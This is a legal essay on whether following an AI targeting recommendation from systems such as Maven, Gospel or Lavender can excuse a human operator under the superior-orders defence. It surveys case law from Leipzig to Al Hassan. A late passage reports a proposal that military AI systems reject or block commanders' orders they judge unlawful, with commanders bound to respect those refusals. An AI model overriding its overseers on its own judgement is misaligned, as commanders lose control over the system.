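# Can following an AI system's recommendation excuse a human operator in armed conflict?

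## AI recommendations in targeting and the law the operator works under

A military AI decision support system is software that analyses data and gives a person information or a proposed course of action, but does not launch attacks. Armed forces use these systems for logistics and planning as well as targeting. In targeting, the output is often a recommendation, which may be a proposed target, a classification of a building or person, or a course of action. Someone then accepts or rejects it. The operator is the person, of any rank, who approves or carries out a strike based on the recommendation.

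Some of the strikes that operators approve will kill people whom the law protects. An operator tried for a war crime over such a strike may answer that the system recommended the target. Soldiers have long made a similar argument, the superior-orders defence, in which the accused asks to go unpunished because a superior ordered the act. This defence sometimes succeeds, but only if the order was not manifestly unlawful, meaning so plainly illegal that anyone in the subordinate's position should recognise it and refuse. Whether a recommendation could ever excuse an operator in the same way depends first on what the operator sees on the screen and what the law requires of them at that moment.

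### What reaches the screen

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts such software by purpose. Descriptive systems present information, for example by collecting reports of enemy positions on one map. Predictive systems might estimate how likely a person is to belong to an armed group. Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. Many products do all three, and the more prescriptive a product is, the more it shapes the decision before the operator sees anything.

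The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, more than four million hours of it by 2019. The data company Palantir supplies the current platform, the Maven Smart System. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the system takes in data from sources including satellites, drones, radars, sensors and intelligence reports, and flags objects including vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the command responsible for the Middle East had 179 separate data sources in 2024.

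Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target in the satellite or drone picture. Blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure. The user selects a detection, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares these by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result, all in the same program. Large language models, so far Anthropic's Claude, let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and help them draft courses of action. Truthdig's *Palantir's 'Workflow' of AI-Directed Death* quotes a video in which a Pentagon official, demonstrating how a detection becomes a target nomination, described the step as "left click, right click, left click".

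So a person can intervene when checking the label, choosing the target, picking the weapon and giving the order. American officials insist that a person does. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper said in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. Cooper confirmed the use of AI tools against Iran but did not name them. Palantir also says that people select and approve the targets. Two years earlier, another official confirmed that Maven had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and said that people double-checked its recommendations.

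These assurances leave open how much the person still has to do. According to CSIS, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds, ten times what they could have managed before. Many teams work in parallel, so this average does not show how long any one operator had. The steps after approval are shrinking too. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with the company in May 2026, that the software can connect sensor to weapon once an operator has approved a target. In one example, the pilot confirmed the engagement by releasing the missile. A former senior defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) saw a fundamental difference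 between a platform that gives people proposed targets to review and one that a military uses to do its targeting directly. The official thought Maven could move from the first to the second.

CSIS infers from the design of Maven's interface that the system speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, because the interface makes it quick to validate what the AI has labelled. However, Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's introduction had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

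### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army and its critics disagree even about what the human operators of the two Israeli systems did. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) deals with buildings and other physical objects, and Lavender deals with people.

The Israel Defense Forces describe both tools in a statement they published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. According to the IDF (2024), Gospel fuses data from many sources and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection. An analyst must then examine the basis of the suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike it. On this account, at least three people are involved before a strike, and none of them may rely on the output alone. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) summarises an earlier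 army post that gave a similar account, in which Gospel recommends a target and a human analyst decides whether to pass the recommendation on to soldiers in the field.

Reporters at the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on unnamed intelligence sources, describe a process closer to a production line. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues' summary of this reporting, personnel went through Gospel's targets with a checklist, and one source complained that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The army reported attacking 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or roughly 430 a day, which shows the scale of the attacks but not the quality of the checks.

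The dispute over Lavender is sharper. Abraham (2024) reported that the army had used the system to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Sources said the system used photographs, mobile phone data, patterns of communication and social media connections (Fortune, 2024). It reportedly used these to give each resident a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The Jerusalem Post, citing people who spoke to the Washington Post, reported that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number.

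Human Rights Watch (2024) explains how such a score is probably produced. In a 2023 presentation, an Israeli intelligence officer described a tool, either Lavender or a closely related one, that uses "positive unlabeled learning". The developers label people whom the army already suspects of belonging to an armed group and leave a much larger population unlabeled. The algorithm identifies characteristics that the suspects share and looks for them in everyone else. A person can therefore score high by resembling earlier suspects, even if nobody has seen them do anything military. Officers reportedly set the threshold above which a person could become a target, and a lower threshold yields a longer list with more mistakes.

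How staff then used Lavender's list is the most contested part of the account. According to the +972 investigation, intelligence staff checked samples of the list by hand for the first two weeks of the war. They stopped when the samples came out 90% accurate, which still meant that one name in ten was wrong. After that, personnel treated the list as "an order". Longreads (2024) reprints the passage in which a source described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, to check that it was a man. Such a short check gives little protection against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

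The IDF rejects nearly all of this. It says Lavender is a database that cross-references existing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack, and that a person's presence in it cannot be the sole ground for targeting them. The army also told the Washington Post, in remarks the NZ Herald carried, that the tools had minimised collateral damage.

Neither side's evidence settles the matter. The reporting relies on anonymous sources whom outsiders cannot question. The army's statement mostly describes what its procedures require, and a rule that an analyst must examine every suggestion does not show that an analyst did so before a particular strike. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army used the tools, or what other intelligence it used with them. Nadibaidze and colleagues also warn that they could not verify the accounts. They mention that some of the accounts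 would be consistent if the army intended Lavender to store intelligence but officers in this war used it to validate targets.

Both sides accept that the tools exist, that they search intelligence for signs of a military connection, and that a human approves each strike. They disagree about what that approval involved, which would matter a great deal to a court. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, goes further and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The army responds that its procedures forbid strikes by category and require an individual assessment for each one.

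### The rules and the parts of a crime

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on how parties to an armed conflict may fight, governs the strike itself. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action, for example through its use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

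Even when the target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. No treaty gives a numerical test for deciding when harm is excessive.

Under the duty to take precautions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

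An attack that breaks one of these rules is unlawful, but the operator has not necessarily committed a crime. A crime requires both prohibited conduct, here approving or launching an attack on people or objects that the law protects, and a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge or other state of mind specified for that crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, ordinarily requires intent and knowledge. Other courts have sometimes accepted recklessness, which means seeing a risk of the unlawful result and going ahead anyway.

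Where both parts are present, the accused may still have a defence. A justification makes the act lawful, so someone who kills an attacker in self-defence has done nothing wrong. An excuse leaves the act wrongful but means the person is not to blame for it. Someone who commits a crime because another person is holding a gun to their child's head has an excuse. The superior-orders defence, where the law allows it, is usually best understood as an excuse, because the order does not make the killing right.

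An operator who says "the system labelled it a weapons store" may mean that they believed the label and so never intended to attack civilians. This is a claim of mistake, and it denies the mental element of the crime. The operator may also mean that they had doubts, or should have had them, but were entitled to follow the system. Only this second claim, which is an excuse, resembles superior orders, and an operator might need it precisely when the claim of mistake has failed.

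### An invented case

Suppose an AI system labels a building in a crowded district a weapons store, with a score of 0.91 out of 1, and recommends a strike to an operator in a targeting cell. The operator has two minutes to accept or reject the recommendation, and accepts it. The building holds no weapons, and the strike kills the displaced families sheltering there. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, open with a very similar building and ask who is responsible, from the programmers to the commanders. The example here is invented and concerns only the operator.

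The score of 0.91 can be read as a 91% chance that the building is a weapons store only if tests have shown that about 91 of every 100 buildings with this score are stores. A system can do well on other measures and still be wrong about most of the buildings it flags. Suppose a system scans 10,000 buildings, 100 of which are weapons stores. It flags 90 of the stores and 1% of the other 9,900 buildings, which is 99 buildings. The system has found 90% of the stores and correctly left 99% of the other buildings unflagged, but only 90 of the 189 flagged buildings, fewer than half, are stores. The operator in the invented case knows the score, but not how often labels with that score have been right.

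The case has six variants. In D, E and F, as in A, nothing within the operator's reach reveals the error.

- **Variant A.** Nothing available to the operator shows that the label is wrong. No screen, file or colleague whom the operator could consult in two minutes would have helped.

- **Variant B.** A second screen shows that the imagery behind the label is three years old. The operator does not look at it. Old data is a real problem in targeting: Human Rights Watch found population figures that matched a ten-year-old census in what appeared to be Israeli operational data, and outdated intelligence apparently played a part in the strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, although *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the exact role of AI there remains undisclosed.

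- **Variant C.** The live video feed in front of the operator shows children in the courtyard.

- **Variant D.** The system nominates the building, and a commander, acting on that nomination, orders the operator to carry out the strike. There is now a human order as well as a recommendation.

- **Variant E.** No one gives an order about this building, but a standing order tells operators to approve everything that scores above 0.9. It resembles what the sources of +972 allege about Lavender and what the IDF deny. A threshold of 0.92 would have spared the building.

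- **Variant F.** Besides the label and the score, the system reports that expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. Software can already estimate the civilian damage from a strike, and Nadibaidze and colleagues list assessing the lawfulness of potential targets among its possible uses. The operator in this variant has received a legal conclusion along with the factual one, on a question for which the law itself supplies no figure.

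## How the superior-orders defence reached its present form

Courts have dealt with orders like the commander's in variant D for more than five centuries. In 1474 a panel of 28 judges from several allied states tried Peter von Hagenbach, who had governed the town of Breisach for the Duke of Burgundy, for murder, rape and other crimes. Hagenbach pleaded that he had obeyed a superior, but the judges condemned him to death. Maogoto's *The Superior Orders Defence* reports that Daniel Axtell, who had commanded the guard at the trial of King Charles I, made the same plea in 1660 and was also condemned to death.

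In *Guilty of Obedience*, Ceccaroni sorts the modern rules into three models. Under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer", only the person who gave the order is criminally responsible. Under absolute liability, the order is never a defence, although a court may reduce the sentence because of it. Under conditional liability, the order excuses the subordinate unless they knew it was unlawful or it was manifestly unlawful.

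### Only the superior answers

The lawyer Lassa Oppenheim gave respondeat superior its best-known form in a 1906 treatise on international law. He wrote that the enemy could not punish soldiers who broke the laws of war on their commanders' orders, because only the commanders were responsible. Oppenheim then wrote Britain's 1912 handbook on land warfare, which made this opinion official doctrine. The United States army adopted nearly the same rule two years later.

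The model drew on the idea that what soldiers do for the state is an act of the state, so individuals do not answer for it. It also suited armed forces that depended on obedience. Sir Graham Bower, a former naval commander, condemned German submarine attacks on merchant ships in 1915 as cruel, but blamed the submarine commanders' superiors. Holding a subordinate responsible, he said, would strike at the foundations of discipline in every army and navy.

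One weakness of the rule was that it could clear a subordinate without anyone else standing trial. Under the American manual, the enemy could punish commanders it captured. But as Maogoto points out, an officer whom the enemy never captured, or whose side won the war, had little to fear.

Doubts about the defence grew before the First World War was over. In 1918 a British government committee recommended that courts trying German war criminals reject the plea if the act was "flagrantly" and "obviously" contrary to the laws of war. German law had never made the defence as broad as Oppenheim did. Section 47 of the Military Penal Code of 1872 made the superior alone responsible in principle, but a court could punish as an accomplice a subordinate who had gone beyond the order or known that its aim was criminal. The German Supreme Court applied this section at Leipzig in 1921.

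### Two hospital ships

The Treaty of Versailles gave the Allies the right to try Germans for war crimes, and by 1920 they had a list of about 20,000 people to investigate. They feared that mass trials would destabilise the new German republic, so they let the court at Leipzig try a small number of cases instead. Two of these concerned attacks on hospital ships, with one ending in acquittal and the other in conviction.

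Lieutenant-Commander Karl Neumann torpedoed the British hospital ship Dover Castle in the Mediterranean on 26 May 1917. He admitted the attack and said that the German Admiralty had ordered it. MONOVA's *Walter Draycott's Great War Chronicle* reports that two months before the attack, Germany had accused its enemies of using hospital ships for military purposes and declared that its submarines would attack any that did not meet certain conditions. According to a 1921 newspaper report, Papers Past's *The Leipzig Trials*, the defence argued at the trial that the British were transporting troops and munitions on hospital ships.

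The court acquitted Neumann on the ground that he had a duty to obey his superiors' orders, according to a Reuter report in the Papers Past archive. Maogoto adds that the judges accepted that Neumann believed the attack was a lawful reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act by which a state tries to make its enemy stop breaking the law. Neumann knew that the target was a hospital ship, but he mistakenly thought he was allowed to sink it because of Admiralty claims that he had little means of checking before he fired. His position is close to that of the operator in variant F, who receives a factual claim and an assurance that the strike is lawful.

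The acquittal worried the British. The Attorney-General told Parliament that German law accepted superior orders as a defence unless the subordinate knew both that the act was unlawful and that his superior knew this (Hansard, 1921). He said English law did not recognise this rule, but did not mention that Britain's own military handbook still contained Oppenheim's rule, which was more generous to subordinates than the German one. Six days later a member asked whether the court had acquitted Neumann partly because it thought such an attack justified when the ship was carrying soldiers wounded on land. The Solicitor-General answered that it had not (Hansard, 1921), meaning that Neumann had an excuse but the sinking was still wrongful.

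The other case began when the German submarine U-86 sank the hospital ship Llandovery Castle off Ireland on 27 June 1918. The ship was returning from Canada with 258 crew and medical staff. German naval orders allowed attacks on hospital ships only inside a certain zone, and the ship was far outside it. The submarine's commander, Helmut Patzig, knew this but suspected that American airmen were on board. He questioned survivors from a lifeboat and found no proof. Most of the submarine's crew then went below. Patzig stayed on deck with his officers Ludwig Dithmar and John Boldt and an experienced gunner, and the submarine opened fire on the lifeboats. Only one lifeboat, carrying 24 people, survived.

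The court concluded that Patzig had wanted to hide the sinking. He left it out of the log, drew a false course on the chart and made the crew promise to keep silent. Since nobody knew where Patzig was, only Dithmar and Boldt stood trial. The judges accepted that the decision had been Patzig's and that subordinates can normally assume an order is legal. They made an exception for an order that everyone, including the accused, knew was unquestionably illegal. An order to kill defenceless people in lifeboats was one of these rare exceptions. Dithmar and Boldt should have refused, and the court thought that Patzig would then have had to give up the plan.

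The court sentenced both men to four years in prison as accessories. It treated their habit of obedience as a mitigating circumstance, because refusing a commander on a submarine would have taken unusual resolve. Neither man stayed in prison for long. Papers Past's *War Criminals* reports that a group of former U-boat officers helped first Boldt and then Dithmar escape.

The same section of the code led to both results. Neumann had an official explanation that, if true, might have made the attack lawful. Dithmar and Boldt had just watched their commander look for such an explanation and find none, and nothing about the ship's cargo could have made it lawful to shoot at people in lifeboats.

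Under Section 47, a subordinate's liability depended on whether they actually knew that the order was criminal. Vallini (2026) explains in *Guidance orders, coercive orders* that the Leipzig judges used the order's obvious illegality as evidence that the two officers did know. Later law made obvious illegality a test in itself. A subordinate who honestly fails to notice an obvious crime has a defence under a test of actual knowledge but not under a test of obviousness.

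### The order is never a defence

Britain and the United States removed Oppenheim's rule from their manuals in 1944. The following year, the Allies ruled out superior orders as a defence in Article 8 of the Nuremberg Charter, under which they tried the leading Nazis, and let the judges consider an order only to reduce the sentence. The Tokyo tribunal's charter was similar. Takemura (2015) notes in *The History of the Defence of Superior Orders* that its wording left the judges some room to consider orders as part of another defence, such as duress or a mistake of law.

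Other courts also rejected the plea. An American military commission refused it to the German general Anton Dostler and sentenced him to death, according to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law-Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949). A British court convicted members of a U-boat crew who had fired at survivors of the steamship Peleus, although they made an argument much like Oppenheim's. Their counsel, quoted in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), relied on an old rule protecting individuals who act as part of a public force.

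In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried officers of the Einsatzgruppen, the SS units that murdered Jews and others behind the eastern front. According to Vallini, the prosecution conceded that subordinates may normally assume their orders are lawful and need not research the background. Citing Llandovery Castle, it argued that this presumption fails when an order is "palpably criminal". The judges agreed that nobody could plead ignorance if the act was "manifestly beyond the scope of the superior's authority". They wrote that a soldier is a reasoning agent, not an automaton. Maogoto adds, from the same case, that a person who approved of the act anyway cannot use ignorance of the order's illegality as a defence.

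This reasoning fits poorly with the rule the judges were applying. If an order is never a defence, it should not matter whether the order was manifestly illegal.

The United Nations nevertheless kept the Nuremberg wording when it set up criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia in 1993 and Rwanda in 1994. Both statutes exclude superior orders as a defence and allow mitigation if justice requires it. They contain little else on defences, as Wharton observes in *Defences to Criminal Liability*, so the judges had to work out the rest from customary law and general principles.

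### Why duress is a separate plea

Defendants after the Second World War commonly pleaded superior orders, duress and military necessity together. Duress means that someone committed a crime because of a serious threat, usually to life or limb. The Yugoslavia tribunal considered how duress relates to orders in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army who took part in shooting hundreds of unarmed men from Srebrenica in July 1995. Erdemović pleaded guilty, but said he had at first refused to shoot and was then told to line up with the victims if he felt sorry for them.

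The trial judges stated that a soldier has a duty to disobey a manifestly illegal order. On appeal in 1997, the judges held by three to two that duress cannot fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people and can only reduce the sentence. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenting judges, thought duress might excuse even this in rare cases, for example if the victims would have died whatever the soldier did.

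Cassese's opinion, which Vallini quotes, also explains why orders and duress are separate. A superior can give an order without threatening anyone. If the order is manifestly illegal, the subordinate must refuse it. If the superior then repeats it and threatens the subordinate's life, the subordinate may plead duress, and the order is no longer legally relevant. The threat could just as well come from a fellow soldier with no authority to command.

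A person under duress usually knows that the act is wrong and does it to escape a threat, whereas a person who relies on an order claims not to have known it was wrong. Vallini adds that the prospect of an ordinary, proportionate punishment for insubordination does not amount to duress, since armies lawfully use such punishments to maintain discipline. Operators whose superiors judge them by the number of targets they produce, as one source alleged about Gospel, may feel pressure to approve recommendations, but this pressure would fall well short of duress.

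### The three conditions of Article 33

The Rome Statute of 1998 was the first statute of an international criminal court to codify defences. Its rule on superior orders was controversial throughout the drafting, according to Takemura, and the result lies between the Nuremberg rule and the more lenient laws of many states. Article 33 begins with the principle that an order from a government or a superior, military or civilian, does not relieve anyone of responsibility. There is an exception only if all of these conditions hold:

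- the person had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order;
- the person was unaware that the order broke the law; and
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

The defence is available only if every condition is met. A subordinate who knows that an order is illegal cannot use the defence, even if nobody else would have recognised the illegality. A subordinate who sincerely believes that a plainly criminal order is lawful cannot use it either. Someone with no legal duty to obey is also excluded, however understandable the mistake, which is an obvious difficulty for an operator who received only a recommendation.

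Article 33 therefore excuses one kind of mistake about the law. Under Article 32, such mistakes are normally no excuse, but the article refers to Article 33 as an exception. The Court read the provisions the same way in its 2024 Al Hassan judgment. Duress and mistake of fact have their own provisions. The superior who gave the order remains liable in any case, because the statute treats ordering a crime as a form of participation in it.

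The second paragraph of Article 33 narrows the defence much further by treating all orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful, so nobody can use the defence against those charges. Aggression, which states added to the Court's jurisdiction later, is a crime of leaders and requires a manifest violation of the United Nations Charter. Takemura thinks the defence would be difficult to use there too, so in practice it is limited to war crimes.

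Ceccaroni explains the distinction by the setting of these crimes. A killing becomes a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and anyone taking part in such an attack can hardly fail to notice that something is wrong. A war crime requires only a connection to an armed conflict, where much killing is legal. Some war crimes, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, are still obvious, but others depend on technical rules or on information that subordinates do not have. A soldier ordered to strike a particular building may find it hard to tell whether it is a military objective, because identifying objectives is generally the leadership's job.

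Some critics of the distinction regard any exception for war crimes as a loophole and would let an order only reduce the sentence. Others object that even a crime against humanity may not look like one to the person who commits it. Enforced disappearance, for example, can consist of refusing to give information, which may look like an ordinary failure of official duty. Ceccaroni thinks it might have been better to follow an American proposal and tie the defence to the accused's military status, since soldiers commit crimes against humanity too.

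Under the current rule, the charge could matter as much to an operator as the facts of the strike. The operator can at least argue for a defence under Article 33 if prosecutors treat the attack on the displaced families as an isolated war crime, but not if they prove that the operator knowingly took part in a systematic attack on civilians. Ceccaroni reports that, under the Court's case law, the defence is also unavailable if the war crime corresponds to a crime against humanity.

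### Did Article 33 change the law?

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 33 departs from customary international law, the unwritten rules that arise when states follow a practice and accept it as legally binding. Paola Gaeta, an international lawyer, argued in 1999 that it does, because customary law had settled on absolute liability, whatever conditions national codes attached to the defence. The statutes of the international tribunals from Nuremberg to Rwanda support this. When national courts asked whether an order was manifestly unlawful, they nearly always found that it was, which gave the same result as an absolute rule. Gaeta also argued that the war crimes listed in the Rome Statute are so blatantly criminal that a conditional defence makes no sense for them.

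Later tribunals have strengthened Gaeta's case. Takemura lists the courts for Sierra Leone, Cambodia and Lebanon and the special panels for East Timor, which all kept the Nuremberg rule even though their founding laws came after the Rome Statute. If Article 33 had only recorded existing law, at least some of them would probably have copied it.

Hilaire McCoubrey took the opposite side in a 2001 article whose title includes the word "restoring" in reference to the defence. Vallini, who cites McCoubrey in support, argues that the rule in Article 33 existed before Nuremberg and continued to operate after it. On this account, the Nuremberg rule was also conditional, but the drafters could exclude the defence without asking about manifest illegality because none of the defendants at the international tribunals could have thought the orders lawful. Most of them were powerful people accused of atrocities.

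The best evidence for this comes from American judges who applied the Nuremberg rule in the later trials. In the High Command case of 1948, German generals had followed orders to have prisoners of war build fortifications. Vallini reports that the judges essentially acquitted them on this point because the law was unclear and the orders were not manifestly criminal. The judgment in the Hostages case of the same year, which the ICRC excerpts, protects a subordinate who lacked wrongful intent, but adds that soldiers are bound to obey only lawful orders.

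According to Maogoto, most states opposed a provision limiting the defence during the 1977 negotiations on new protocols to the Geneva Conventions, because they thought it gave too little weight to discipline. Some may have objected only to the wording. But customary law depends on what states accept, and if most would not accept even a treaty limit on the defence, it is hard to see how an absolute rule against it could have bound them all.

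Most of the court record fits both theories, since the defence fails under either when the order was to murder prisoners or civilians. Only cases in which the illegality was not obvious can help decide between them, and the few there are favour Vallini's theory only slightly. High Command, for instance, could mean only that the generals lacked criminal intent, which would have cleared them under an absolute rule as well. Gaeta's theory better explains what the statutes say, while Vallini's better explains how judges reasoned in doubtful cases.

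The answer matters little at the International Criminal Court, which applies Article 33 either way, but it matters more for any future tribunal that has to choose a rule. Takemura sees almost no chance that the defence will succeed before an international court, because these courts try senior people for the gravest crimes. National courts mostly accept the defence if the subordinate did not know the order was unlawful and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An operator in a targeting cell is not senior and would be much more likely to face a national court or a court martial than a trial in The Hague.

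## Whether a machine's recommendation counts as an order

Article 33, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, mentions orders but not recommendations. An operator who accepted a recommendation would therefore have to show that there was an order and a legal duty to obey whoever gave it before a court considered what the operator knew or how obvious the illegality was.

### What the Court said in Al Hassan

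The International Criminal Court first dealt with the defence in the case of Al Hassan Ag Abdoul Aziz. He belonged to the Islamic police in Timbuktu, in northern Mali, when the armed groups Ansar Dine and Al-Qaida in the Islamic Maghreb controlled the city in 2012 and early 2013. The Independent's *Lawyer says alleged Mali extremist was only obeying orders* reports that his lawyer argued he was just a police officer carrying out court orders and could have been killed for disobeying. The court's *Questions and answers* (2024) states that the judges convicted him by majority in June 2024 of some of the war crimes and crimes against humanity he was charged with.

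The judges discuss superior orders in three pages near the end of the 822-page judgment. Fin-Jasper Langmack, who works in the legal department of the German Foreign Office, argues in Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium* that even this discussion was unnecessary. The judges said they could have dismissed the plea simply because the defence had offered nothing to support it. Their further remarks did not affect the outcome, so later judges could easily depart from them.

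Vallini reports that the judges defined an order as an explicit or implied demand, spoken or written, that someone addresses to a particular person or group, either individually or by function. Civilians can give such orders too, but only in a hierarchy that resembles a military one. Under this definition, a superior need not use the word "order" and could address the demand to whoever is on duty at a certain console. But a proposal that the recipient is free to decline is not a demand, so it is not an order.

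The judges considered the plea of someone who had served an armed group, and so implicitly rejected some commentators' view that only a state can impose a duty to obey. Langmack agrees with the judges on this point. Ansar Dine ran Timbuktu as a government and punished people severely under its own law, so its members faced the same dilemma as soldiers of a state, whether or not the court recognised that law.

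The judges also said that Article 33 protects only people who commit a crime, not those who assist with or contribute to someone else's. They relied on the wording of Article 33, which refers to a crime that a person has "committed", while the article on other defences refers more to a person's conduct. Langmack objects that the statute often uses "commit" loosely. For example, it gives the right to remain silent to people suspected of having committed a crime, and that right surely also covers those suspected of instigating one. For much of the drafting, Article 33 referred to what a person did, and nobody recorded a reason for the late change to "commit". A soldier who organises supplies from a distant command centre may also find it harder to recognise a crime than the soldier who carries it out.

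Vallini finds it paradoxical that the main perpetrator could have an excuse when a mere helper could not, and suggests that the judges may have been thinking of lawful orders that a subordinate carries out in a criminal way. Suppose a superior orders a soldier to take weapons to a certain place, and the soldier leaves them there for mercenaries who use them to massacre civilians. The soldier has helped with a crime that the superior never ordered. On this reading, the limit would matter much less. But if later judges take it literally, it could deny the excuse to many people in a targeting cell, such as an analyst who confirms a label and passes it on.

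Langmack sees some appeal in the judges' refusal to allow the defence for a war crime that is also a crime against humanity, because a subordinate has to judge the act, not its legal classification. But the rule that automatically excludes the defence for crimes against humanity was a diplomatic concession to states that wanted no defence at all. It does not show that all these crimes are obviously unlawful.

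### What a legal duty to obey involves

Refusing an order is a crime in many armed forces. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard quote the British Armed Forces Act 2006, under which a soldier who intentionally or recklessly disobeys a lawful command can go to prison for up to ten years.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the person must have had a duty to obey orders from the superior in question, but the particular order need not have been binding. A private has a general duty to obey the captain even if one of the captain's orders turns out to be illegal. The defence can therefore apply even though soldiers have to obey only lawful commands and so never have a duty to commit a war crime. Opponents of the defence argued when states negotiated the Statute that this limit would prevent it from ever applying.

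To apply this to the invented case, suppose the building had really been a weapons store and the operator had rejected the strike. If a court martial could then have convicted the operator of disobedience, someone had given an order and the operator had a duty to follow it. The operator was free to refuse if the worst likely consequence was an awkward conversation with a superior.

The answer could vary between countries. Grimal and Pollard report that German soldiers should not carry out an order that violates human dignity, is of no use for service, or cannot reasonably be expected of them. In 2005 a German court acquitted a major who had refused to work on a NATO information technology project because it might support the war in Iraq, which he considered unlawful. The court called for a "thinking" obedience. An American lieutenant, Ehren Watada, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 for much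 the same reason, but failed to convince a court and eventually left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German operator would have more freedom than an American one to refuse a strike, and so might find it harder to show that they had to approve it.

### Guidance and coercion

Vallini distinguishes two functions of an order, one guiding and one coercive. The guiding function is to tell people what is right to do. War suspends the ordinary rule against killing, so soldiers must work out when they may kill and whom. An order gives them a clear answer from someone in authority, and they may be relieved to let that person take responsibility. The coercive function comes from military discipline, since armies train soldiers to obey at once, often without time to think, and punish those who refuse.

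Vallini reads Article 33 as requiring an order to both guide and coerce the subordinate. The guidance is part of why the subordinate did not realise that the act was a crime, and the coercion is why the law does not expect them to have stopped and questioned it. People who comply uncritically without being under coercive discipline have no comparable excuse.

Vallini's example is the captain of the Asso 28, an Italian-flagged civilian ship that rescued 101 people from a makeshift boat. Instead of contacting the authorities responsible for rescues, the captain obeyed a man who called himself a Libyan customs officer and told him to hand the migrants over to the Libyan coastguard. The Italian courts convicted him under Italian law, not Article 33, but the problem is similar because he took instructions from someone he had no duty to obey.

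A recommendation can strongly guide an operator. It picks out one building among thousands, gives it a label and a precise score, and appears in software that the operator's superiors have approved. But most of this guidance is about facts. Vallini thinks that orders rarely mislead subordinates about the facts, because commanders usually want them to know what they are doing. The typical danger is that an order makes a criminal act seem permissible. With a targeting system, the operator is more likely to be mistaken about the facts than about the law. The operator in variant A knows that attacking displaced families is forbidden but does not know that they are in the building.

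Variant F is closer to Vallini's model because the system also reports that the expected civilian harm is within the legal limit. The operator may therefore know that civilians will die and still believe the strike is lawful. However, a report that a strike is permitted is not an order to carry it out.

The software itself cannot charge an operator with disobedience or send anyone to prison. A recommendation may still leave the operator very little time to think, and Vallini counts lack of time among the conditions that produce instinctive obedience. The two-minute limit in the invented case could have this effect. But whoever designed the process also gave the operator the power to reject the strike, which makes little sense unless they wanted the operator to exercise some judgement. Even if operators hardly ever use this power, they have no legal duty to accept a recommendation just because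 they usually do.

If the Israeli army's account of its procedures for using Lavender is right, an analyst who simply followed the output could not claim to have obeyed an order, and would have disobeyed the procedure. If the army's critics are right that staff treated the output as an order, that would help an operator only if a superior had explicitly or implicitly told them to do so.

### Could the machine itself be the superior?

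Grimal and Pollard ask whether a machine could give an order to a human combatant. They consider future "embodied" AI systems, such as a humanoid member of a special forces team, which they expect to make decisions well enough to seem conscious. Their examples of links in a chain of command include one from an autonomous weapon to a human.

Much of Grimal and Pollard's argument is about the opposite situation, in which a human gives an order and the machine refuses it. They propose a system that would first check that an order was authentic and then keep checking whether the attack complied with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. It would also compare the order with other treaties and national doctrine. If the order failed these checks, the machine could request a new one, reject it, or block similar orders in future. Grimal and Pollard think the duty to take precautions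 will sometimes oblige commanders to use such machines and to "respect" their refusals.

That would give a machine considerable influence over its commanders, but it would not make the machine a superior. The commander's duty not to attack would come from the law on precautions. People would not have to attack whenever a machine approved a target, because the law of war does not require an army to strike every lawful target it finds.

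The text of Article 33 is a more direct obstacle. According to Vallini, a superior has power and control over subordinates within a formal hierarchy. The statute also treats ordering a crime as a way of taking part in it, and the Court can try only human beings. If software counted as a superior, a criminal order could be given without anyone having committed the crime of ordering. The drafters evidently assumed that both the superior and the subordinate would be human.

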